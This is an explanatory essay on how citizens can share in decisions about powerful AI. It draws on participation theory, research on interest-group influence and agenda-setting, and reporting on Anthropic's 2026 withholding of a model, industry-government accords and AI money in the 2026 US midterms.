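# How Citizens Can Decide Together About Powerful AI: The Conditions, from Town to World

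## What it means for a public to decide about AI

People in many countries now argue over how artificial intelligence (AI) should develop and who should decide. They argue mostly about powerful AI, meaning systems whose development or use could change an economy, a state's security or the distribution of power, along with the data centres and other infrastructure those systems run on. Companies, officials and experts make most decisions about these systems. Political scientists have studied for decades how ordinary citizens can share in decisions this important, usually on subjects such as constitutions or city budgets. Since about 2023, governments, charities and AI companies have tried some of the same methods on AI.

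On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, mainly because of the risk of hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic instead gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

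The company made that decision, and even its own voluntary safety policy did not require it. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had final say over the risk analysis, but Anthropic wrote only that "we decided" about the release itself. Outside testers, some from government bodies, had examined the model beforehand, and the Trump administration soon took an interest. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) covers a meeting on 17 April between the White House and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that by the end of the month the administration opposed the company's plan to extend access to 120 firms. The reported objection was a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) records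 that Anthropic denied any shortage and called its talks with the government collaborative. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker system.

Congress could have made this decision instead, by passing a law on who may release a model that breaks into computers. An agency could have required a licence, or a panel of citizens could have weighed the danger to hospitals and banks against the value of a better programming tool. There are fair reasons why a company decided first. The model was new, details of unrepaired flaws had to stay secret, and a firm can settle in days what takes a legislature a year. But the question was only partly technical. Engineers can estimate the chance of a break-in,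 but they have no special authority on whether other people should bear that risk, which is a question of values. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He may be right, but as Austin replies, nobody elected him to make that choice.

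The same question arose again in November 2026, when staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the firms and whether to continue training new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

### Who decides now

Companies choose what to build, how to test it and when to sell it. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University count that industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. On 29 September 2026 leaders of six firms (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord with President Trump that left most of this power with the companies. Each firm promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The promises are voluntary.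 *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the text contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

National governments write the laws, run the agencies that enforce them, and buy and use AI themselves. Anthropic, for instance, had earlier quarreled with the administration because it refused to let the military use its software without conditions. In the United States, the executive branch did much of the deciding in 2026. Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, opened an investigation into several of them, and its chairman then joined the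 White House group that manages relations with those same firms. Austin calls this undemocratic, since polls show that most Americans want safeguards even if they cause delay. That goes a little far, because voters did elect the president. The stronger complaint is that officials and executives settled these matters in private meetings, without debate in any legislature.

Local planning bodies, such as town councils and zoning boards, decide whether a data centre can be built and on what terms. Frontier AI cannot run without these buildings, so the decisions matter even though they look minor beside a model release. Daly cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17 per cent worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent.

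Standards bodies write the technical rules for testing and reporting. Some, like the International Organization for Standardization, are long established. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that nobody would supervise the new body, whereas a federal agency supervises the stockbrokers' one.

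The last group is states negotiating with each other, and what they agree, or fail to agree, limits everyone else. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) write that the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage, and that American companies use that fear as their main argument against binding rules at home. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that neither a few countries nor a few billionaires should decide AI's future. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes him and responds that they are the ones deciding it.

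There is no single place where "the public" could intervene in decisions about AI. A polity is a community that can make decisions binding on its members, such as a town, a state or a union of states. A town can refuse a data centre but has no say over what anyone trains inside one built elsewhere. No polity yet includes everyone a frontier model affects.

### Four degrees of influence

A public's real influence over any of these decisions can range from almost none to a great deal. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), a study of American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, sets out the best-known scale. It has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, though Arnstein acknowledged that there might be 150 in real life. For AI, four degrees are usually enough: being informed, being consulted, recommending and deciding.

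Being informed means that those in charge tell people what they have done or plan to do. The Mythos system card is a generous example. It runs to more than 240 pages, and in it Anthropic admitted to finding oversights late in its own evaluation. Outsiders could study the card and object, but only after the company had made up its mind. Arnstein thought information could be the most important first step towards real participation, but she had watched officials misuse it. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives asked why a white district was to get four of six small playgrounds. A city official gave a long explanation about costs per square foot that most residents could not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan. A talk on model evaluations could easily lead people to endorse a plan without understanding the reasons for it.

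When the public is consulted, those in charge ask for its opinions but remain free to ignore them. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists Engaged California, the state's programme for gathering residents' views, among current efforts on AI. Some AI companies also run consultations. Opinion polls are another form of consultation. Austin cites one in which 86 per cent of Americans would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and another in which 63 per cent favoured a pause. Such polls are good evidence that people are worried but weaker evidence about policy, because respondents may not know what the options are. Arnstein noted that survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted safe playgrounds, but most of the women did not know what else was on offer. She suspected that the option of free health insurance would have changed their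 answers. Consultation can still work. Planners in Denver meant to teach poor residents to avoid overpriced local shops, until the residents explained that those shops gave them credit. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Citizens do more when they make recommendations. They study a problem, develop their own proposals and submit them to an authority that makes the final decision. Rose's AI example is the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, in Washington State. Arnstein criticized arrangements in which officials let citizens advise but kept the right to decide, calling them "placation". She objected partly because officials hand-picked the advisers, a problem that choosing members by lottery avoids. The rest of her objection still applies wherever an authority can set aside a recommendation without giving reasons.

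A public decides about AI when the citizens' own choice is binding. The clearest cases so far are local, such as a town's voters accepting or rejecting a data centre at the polls.

### Four ways for a public to act

Citizens most often act by electing representatives. An election lets millions of people dismiss a government peacefully, and it gives the winners the backing they need to get things done. But it is a poor way to decide any single issue, since one vote has to cover taxes, schools and AI together. The political scientist Mark Warren argues in *Democratic Innovation and Representative Democracy* (2025) that competition between parties also tends to increase polarisation, especially where the winner takes the whole district. He reports that 72 per cent of Americans in 1960 rejected the statement that people have no say in what the government does, but only 27 per cent did by 2020.

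Voters can also decide a question directly through a ballot measure, a proposal they accept or reject at the polls. Every voter has an equal say on the issue, and officials cannot quietly drop the result if the vote is binding. But voters can only say yes or no to wording that someone else drafted, and many will have spent only a few minutes on the evidence.

A third way relies on sortition, which means choosing people for a public task by lottery. The ancient Athenians filled most of their offices this way. Its main modern form is the mini-public, a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot to resemble a population, who study and discuss a public question. They meet to deliberate, which means weighing evidence and reasons in discussion before they judge. Deliberation differs from bargaining, in which people trade concessions, and from ordinary polling, in which they report what they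 already think. A citizens' assembly is a larger and longer mini-public, commonly of 50 to 200 people, that agrees on written recommendations. In a deliberative poll, participants don't have to agree; researchers survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion to measure how opinion has changed. In one American example, "America in One Room", the political scientist James Fishkin and his team brought together a national sample before the 2020 election, and Warren reports a remarkable fall in polarisation among participants.

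Mini-publics give participants time and material to learn about an issue, which a ballot measure does not. Warren finds limited evidence so far that citizens with populist leanings trust them more than they trust elected legislatures. But mini-publics are small, so nearly everyone in the polity takes no part, learns nothing new, and must take the conclusions of a hundred strangers on trust. They also normally have no power except what an authority lends them.

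The fourth way is organised pressure, such as marches, petitions, strikes and lawsuits. Demonstrators marched through central London for AI safety on 21 November 2026, and Landemore and Tang mention more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who called on the US government to back an international slowdown. People can apply pressure without anyone's permission, and it can bring a neglected issue to officials' attention within days. But participants select themselves, so their numbers reflect how strongly they feel and how well they are organised more than what the population thinks. A wealthy industry can also organise pressure of its own.

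Governments often combine these methods. In Ireland, mini-publics on abortion and marriage equality led to national referendums in which voters approved change. The German-speaking region of Belgium has made mini-publics a regular part of its parliament's work, where they mostly help set the agenda.

### How to judge a decision, and what counts as a condition

Warren (2017), in *A Problem-Based Approach to Democratic Theory*, suggests that people should stop asking which model of democracy is best and ask what problems a democratic system has to solve. He names three. It must give people the power to be included, it must form a collective agenda and a collective will, and it must be able to reach decisions. Five tests for a public decision about AI follow fairly naturally, if the forming of a will is split into what people know and how they reason, and if one more test is added for what happens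 afterwards:

- Inclusion: did the people whom the decision affects, or people like them, have a real chance to take part?
- Information: did the participants know the relevant facts and the full range of options, including options that the organisers disliked?
- Quality of reasoning: did they weigh the evidence and answer one another's arguments, or did they go along with the loudest voice?
- Influence on the outcome: would the result have been different if the public had concluded something else?
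- Acceptance by the losers: do those who wanted another result treat this one as binding, even while they campaign to reverse it?

The last test, acceptance, is closely related to legitimacy, which gives those bound by a decision, including those who lost, reason to accept it. A decision can have one without the other, since losers may submit to an unfair one out of fear or weariness, or fight a fair one. Acceptance still matters in practice because, as Warren warns in his later work, democracy fails when it cannot turn conflict away from violence and into talking and voting.

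Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold the model back does well on some of these tests and badly on others. The people who made it were well informed and published their reasoning in unusual detail, but the wider public had no part in it and no influence over it. The decision may still have been wise, and a public vote might have produced a worse one. Information and reasoning mainly affect whether a decision is wise, while inclusion and influence affect whether it belongs to the public, and a process can easily achieve one without the other. There is no agreed way to combine the tests into a single score, and people designing a process usually have to choose which test to do less well on. A referendum may include everyone but inform hardly anyone, while a citizens' assembly often informs its members well but includes few people.

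A condition here is something that raises the chance that citizens make such a decision and make it wisely. Few conditions are necessary and probably none is sufficient. Ireland's constitutional convention of 2012, for example, seated elected politicians beside citizens drawn by lot, and the politicians were so impressed that they supported further mini-publics on harder subjects. Warren infers that politicians who understand the method are more likely to use it. Such experience is not necessary, because a parliament can take up an assembly's proposals even if none of its members ever sat in one, and it is not sufficient, because a minister who admired the assembly can still lose office before the report arrives.

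## How public concern about AI becomes a political decision

Citizens can decide about AI only if the question reaches a body with the power to settle it, and widespread concern may not be enough to get it there. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered American voters in September 2026. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI, and half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. But AI ranked last among 13 issues they might care about.

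Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety laws, had just launched the organisation that commissioned this poll. The first result is not very surprising, because few people would pick billionaires over "the public" in any survey. The last-place result is more believable, because his group would presumably have preferred a high rank.

AI lacked salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues when they act or vote. Political scientists have studied the consequences of low salience for decades, and most of their findings apply to AI, although their best-known studies are about other issues.

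### Why majorities often lose

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a law benefits a group, every member gains whether or not she helped to get it passed. If the law is worth V to the whole group and one member receives a fraction F of that, she will pay for a campaign costing C by herself only if F × V is greater than C. In a group of a few large firms, one often gains enough to pay, but in a group of millions of citizens nobody does. Since one person's small donation hardly changes the odds of success, each citizen does best to leave the work to others.

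Suppose a law on AI testing is worth $10 to each of 200 million adults, and a campaign for it costs $50 million. The law is worth $2 billion in total, forty times the cost of the campaign, but no individual citizen would gain by paying for the campaign. A company that expects the law to cost it $500 million would have reason to fund the whole campaign against it.

Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something outsiders don't get, such as a trade union's insurance. The environmental and civil rights movements show that this is too gloomy. Gunnar Trumbull argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that diffuse groups such as consumers win fairly often, because politicians find it easier to defend a policy that plainly serves the public. Still, Olson's argument describes AI money well. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power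 in the Midterms* (2026) lists the largest donors to Leading the Future, the main campaign group for light regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025 alone. The campaign for stricter rules has also relied on a large donor. Its main group, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Citizens who want AI regulation have therefore depended heavily on a company it would cover.

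Money influences political decisions most when the public pays little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers of companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Senior managers mostly got the rules they wanted, largely regardless of which party governed. Voters paid no attention to such a technical subject, so politicians had little to gain by mastering it. They relied on the managers' expertise and put managers on the working groups that drafted the rules. Journalists also tended to adopt the managers' view. But when the public became angry about executive pay, politicians competed to take the public's side, and the managers' expertise and access counted for less.

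AI has both quiet and noisy politics. Technical standards and private talks with the White House are quiet, and the voluntary accord that six firms signed in September 2026, which has no penalties, is roughly what Culpepper would predict. The fight over preemption was noisy. Preemption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules, and many AI companies wanted Congress to do this to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump pursued the same goal through an executive order that threatened some federal broadband funds for states with AI laws his administration thought onerous. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* calls the order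 a challenge to the will of voters in Republican and Democratic states alike. But noise can also hinder debate. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group, complained that opponents now label even narrow preemption proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone discusses what they would do.

In 2020, Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued that companies such as Amazon can stay powerful even when a political fight draws wide public attention, because their customers like the service and resent politicians who threaten it. AI companies may gain the same protection as people grow dependent on their products, though American voters showed little sign of this in 2026.

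### Whose preferences predict policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure how often majorities lose. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether it favoured a policy change. For each proposed change, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

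The preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when taken separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. The coefficient is roughly how much the chance of adoption rises as support goes from lowest to highest. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured.

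The data do not quite support newspaper reports that this proved America was an oligarchy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent side got its way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, and even then the two groups' levels of support were usually close. Omar Bashir (2015) objected that the original model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and that its method could hide real influence by ordinary people. Gilens replied to such critics that getting what you want because richer people want it too is not influence, and would fail you whenever they changed their minds. He has a point, but I think the critics have shown convincingly that the dataset contains too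 few real disagreements to support a figure as stark as 0.03.

A less famous result survived the dispute and matters more for AI. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. American institutions make it hard to do anything new, whoever wants it. Where older laws exist, inaction preserves an earlier public decision, but there are few laws on powerful AI yet, so inaction mostly leaves the choices with the companies. The same bias against change can occasionally help supporters of AI regulation, as it did in 2025, when opponents of state AI laws needed Congress to act.

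### When an issue gets its chance

Policy does change, sometimes quickly. John Kingdon held 247 interviews with people in and around the US government, mainly on health and transport, for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), to find out why some subjects suddenly got attention. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately and have to coincide. People must come to see a condition as a problem, often after an accident or a striking statistic. Specialists must have a workable, affordable and publicly tolerable policy ready, which can take years to prepare. And the politics must be favourable, which usually depends on an election, a change of officials or a shift in what politicians believe the national mood to be. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, and a "policy entrepreneur" has to connect a solution to the problem before the window closes.

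Critics say the theory is better at explaining policy windows after they open than at predicting them, and that its three parts are less separate than Kingdon said. It is still useful to organisers. Kingdon found that presidents, parties and the press strongly influence which subjects come up, while less visible specialists largely determine which options get considered. Public anger can therefore put AI on the agenda, but the legislature may still end up choosing between two bills that lobbyists drafted.

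### What voters said in November 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, were the first American national test of AI as an electoral issue. The polls look contradictory at first. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll that asked people to name in their own words the issue that would decide their vote. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres, while 22 per cent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3 per cent chose AI as the country's most important problem. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) cites a Gallup poll that placed AI tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. But Cato also reports that 55 per cent of voters in Ohio and 57 per cent in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor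 in their vote for Congress. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives 56 per cent, from another report of the polling.

The questions differ because a voter who rates each issue in turn can call all of them major, while a voter asked for her single most important issue has to choose, and very few people will choose AI over the cost of living. More people rated corruption and the cost of living as major than rated AI that way, and AI came last in several of the NBC exit polls, which question people about the vote they have cast. AI therefore seems to have been a real concern for perhaps half the electorate and the deciding one for almost nobody. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

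An issue's low priority with voters matters less when they vote on that issue alone. On the same day, voters approved nearly all of about 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

### What the campaign money bought

Leading the Future and Public First work through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time of NDTV Profit's count.

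That apparent victory for the industry's group is almost no evidence that its money changed a result, because of the races it chose. As early as March, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* observed that Leading the Future was backing candidates who were going to win anyway, while Public First put money into close contests. One Texas Republican got $747,550 from Leading the Future's conservative arm and won his primary, the contest for his party's nomination, without a run-off. Such spending may still buy goodwill, and it makes the group look formidable.

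The industry did poorly in contested races. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counts only one competitive race that Leading the Future entered in the general election, the Senate race in South Carolina. Its candidate lost, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Estimates of what the group and its allies spent there range from about $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Hashim says that safety groups "won big", but this overstates Public First's results, since seven of its 17 candidates lost.

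*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports a more dramatic total, with crypto and AI groups spending $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money in a single race, against the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown. The total also includes spending by groups that favour AI regulation, so it does not measure how the anti-regulation side did.

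The most telling figure may be the small amount both networks spent in the autumn. An Intercept analysis of official records, published five days before the vote and relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter thought they had pulled back once they saw how the public felt about data centres and AI. That fits Culpepper's theory, though the networks may also have preferred primaries because fewer people vote in them and advertising has more effect.

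### The Bores campaign

Alex Bores was the one candidate Leading the Future set out to defeat. As a state assemblyman, he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which had spent more than $40 million against Brown in 2024. Brown's loss frightened many other politicians.

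Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by about 39 per cent to 35. People on both sides have since said that industry money crushed a critic. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write that Big Tech's money "buried" Bores, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*.

Spending reports filed with the Federal Election Commission make that hard to accept. Think Big (2026), Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, reported on 10 June that it had spent $6.46 million on the Bores race so far. The final figure was $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker that links to the filings. But groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million to help Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. More than $13 million of this came from an arm of Public First, though that figure is approximate because NDTV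 Profit reports $15 million. Lasher had at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and the endorsements of the retiring congressman and the governor. Gothamist puts all outside spending in the race at more than $39 million, which is consistent with these sums.

The AI money in the race favoured Bores by more than two to one, and the largest sum behind his opponent had nothing to do with AI. It isn't clear that the attacks hurt him. He was far from the lead when Leading the Future picked him as its first target in November 2025, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attention had boosted his campaign. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning was 10 per cent that November and 31 per cent on the day before the vote.

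Neither side made AI the deciding issue in the primary, despite $27 million in spending. Lasher removed much of the difference between the candidates on AI by promising to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them (Fortune, 2026). A voter who cared moderately about AI could choose him for his experience without feeling that she had given anything up.

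The money may have discouraged legislation in ways that vote counts wouldn't show. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against one colleague might quietly drop her own bill. That threat probably weakened in November, when Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio against even more crypto money than in 2024, and Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House.

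### Did AI move votes?

Within weeks of the 2026 midterms, analysts disagreed about how much AI had mattered, though they were partly assessing different things. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, called AI a "newly prominent issue" and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. It covered what candidates campaigned on and what Congress would do next, but did not estimate how many votes AI had shifted. Hashim, writing for the newsletter Transformer the morning after the vote, judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim also expected Congress to act, and sooner than most others did.

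Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on survey researchers' August poll of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Among these opponents, 48 per cent planned to vote for the local Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. This suggests that the issue may have helped Democrats, but it is a correlation from a single survey, and people who already leaned towards the Democrats in 2026 may have adopted their party's view of data centres.

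Exit polls point to a more ordinary explanation. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, driven largely by prices and personal finances. Another CBS News report, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. If the issue had been strong enough to change many votes, it should have changed the votes of these Republicans.

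The parties, however, behaved as if AI mattered. Hashim and colleagues note that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. In almost half of the key House races, the party's public guidance to outside groups mentioned AI or data centres. Campaigns can misjudge voters, but they test their messages and have strong reasons not to waste money. AI probably mattered mostly as an example of things people already resented, such as high electricity bills and the influence of billionaires. It may have decided a few close races, though nobody will be able to identify which ones.

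Who is right may not matter for the agenda, because Kingdon's national mood is whatever politicians believe it to be. Brown won in Ohio, and the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, lost. Three weeks before the election, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the federal communications regulator, had predicted that if both happened, everybody in politics would conclude that the revolt against AI was real.

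Hashim expected Congress to pass a strong bill, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, in the first months of 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is less confident that one will pass. Trump can veto a bill, most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats hold about 55, and the Democrats themselves disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. In Kingdon's terms, the problem has plenty of attention and the politics have improved, but supporters have not yet settled on one policy.

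### Signs that an issue is ready

An organiser who waits for AI to top the polls could wait for ever, since few issues ever do. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small number of intense voters can be enough, and gun control and abortion have long worked that way. The better signs are more specific than a rank in a poll:

- People raise the subject without prompting and connect it with their own lives. In a story that Mother Jones republished from the news outlet Capital B, Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said that people at almost every door brought up utility bills and data centres. If they talk only about "AI" in general, the organiser probably doesn't yet have a question they could decide.

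- Support survives the other side's arguments. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) used a method that others could copy: respondents read short arguments for and against each of 79 economic policies and then had to choose. Support still exceeded opposition on 61 of them. CSAIP is an advocacy group, and a sentence of argument is much milder than a real campaign, so a proposal that fails even this test is not ready.

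- A written proposal exists, and a particular body has the legal power to adopt it. "Regulate AI" does not qualify. A bill that requires outside audits before release does.

- There is a date by which somebody must act, such as a permit hearing, a budget or the start of a new legislature. Without one, officials can agree with everybody and do nothing.

- Opponents have begun to give ground before they have to. Abbott had welcomed data centres to Texas, but in August 2026, with an election coming, he froze new connections to the grid. (Requests had also reached more than five times the grid's record peak, so fear of voters was not his only reason.)

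- Supporters have the people and money to keep going after they win. The coalition that won 99 to 1 in the Senate had to defend the same state laws against an executive order five months later.

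## Trust, public information and the spread of power

Good public decisions about AI depend partly on conditions that take years to build and that an organiser cannot create by running a meeting well. People have to believe that taking part is worth their time, and it helps if they have debated with strangers before. They also need information that no interested party has slanted, and those in power need some reason to listen to them.

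### Distrust of both parties

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled American adults about AI in September 2026. Their joint polls normally use a panel recruited from randomly sampled home addresses, which makes them more reliable than surveys of people who volunteer online. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent wanted it faster. About 4 in 10 trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on AI. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought their own side was better equipped to deal with AI.

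Other polls had roughly similar results. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, 33 per cent called both parties inadequate on AI policy (The Washington Times, 2026). In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Distrust was lower in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, where 47 per cent had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively and 44 per cent had some or a lot. Pew asked about the country and Fox about the federal government, which may explain part of the difference.

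Voters don't agree on an alternative either. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, in which 28 per cent wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. None of the answers listed in the article was a body of citizens, so we can't tell from it whether people would have preferred one.

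Distrust can make people want a citizens' assembly and also doubt that it will matter. Someone who thinks politicians serve their donors has reason to want ordinary people involved, but also to expect politicians to ignore their recommendations. Pilet, Bol, Vittori and Paulis (2023) surveyed 15 Western European countries and found the strongest support for citizens' assemblies among people who had less education, felt less competent in politics and disliked elites. That support depended partly on whether they expected an assembly to reach the conclusions they wanted, so some of it would probably disappear after an unwelcome result.

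Ron Theusch, a lorry driver from rural Minnesota, expects self-driving lorries to take his job. He told the AP in an interview about AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The sociologist William Gamson argued in *Power and Discontent* (1968) that distrust moves people to act mainly when they also feel able to influence events. An organiser who wants people like Theusch to take part therefore needs to show them a mandate, meaning an authority's prior commitment about what it will do with their conclusions. Reassuring them that the government means well is unlikely to work, and they may be right to doubt it.

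Rose hopes that public participation will itself restore trust. He cites Audrey Tang's account of Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 while Tang and others introduced online consultation. But Tang helped to run the programme, so the account is not independent. Trust may also have risen because voters replaced the government in 2016 and because Taiwan kept Covid-19 almost entirely out in 2020. Consultation may have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of these events.

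### Civic habits

John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans dislike political argument and would gladly leave decisions to capable people with nothing to gain from them. If they were right, inviting citizens to deliberate about AI would give people a chore they never asked for.

Michael Neblo and colleagues tested this in *Who Wants to Deliberate – And Why?* (2010). They asked a national sample of Americans whether they would take part in various kinds of deliberation, and invited people to a real online discussion with their own member of Congress. Willingness was much more common than the sceptics had predicted, and was highest among those who usually stay away from party politics, including younger people, ethnic minorities and people on low incomes. Neblo and colleagues concluded that many people avoid politics because of the form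 it usually takes, and see deliberation as a partial alternative. The offer was attractive, though, because an evening online with a member of Congress takes little time and feels important, whereas a citizens' assembly on AI might take up several weekends.

Whether societies can build this willingness is harder to establish. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), Robert Putnam compared the regional governments that Italy set up in 1970 and found that they passed budgets more promptly and answered citizens better where people belonged to more sports clubs and choral societies. But these regions also differed in wealth and in centuries of history. Tom van der Meer and Erik van Ingen (2009) found that members of associations in 17 European countries were more active in politics, mostly because active people join associations in the first place. Dense networks also don't always help democracy. Satyanath,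 Voigtländer and Voth (2017) found that in 229 German towns and cities between the wars, the Nazi Party recruited members faster where there were more clubs.

The causal evidence on education is better. Democracy Prep, a network of American schools with a civic mission, admits pupils by lottery, so researchers can compare applicants who won a place with similar ones who lost. Brian Gill and colleagues (2020) did this for more than 1,000 applicants and estimated that attending the school raised later voting by about 12 percentage points. Because both groups had applied, keener families are unlikely to explain the difference. But the result comes from one network, and the effect of its years of civic teaching can't be separated from that of everything else the schools did.

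Jury service is closer to deliberation. John Gastil and colleagues (2008) used court and voting records to compare American jurors who deliberated on a case with others whose service ended before they could. Among people who had seldom voted before, deliberating in a criminal trial raised later turnout by a few percentage points. They found no effect for civil trials. Jurors don't choose whether a defendant pleads guilty halfway through a trial, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the experience itself changes people.

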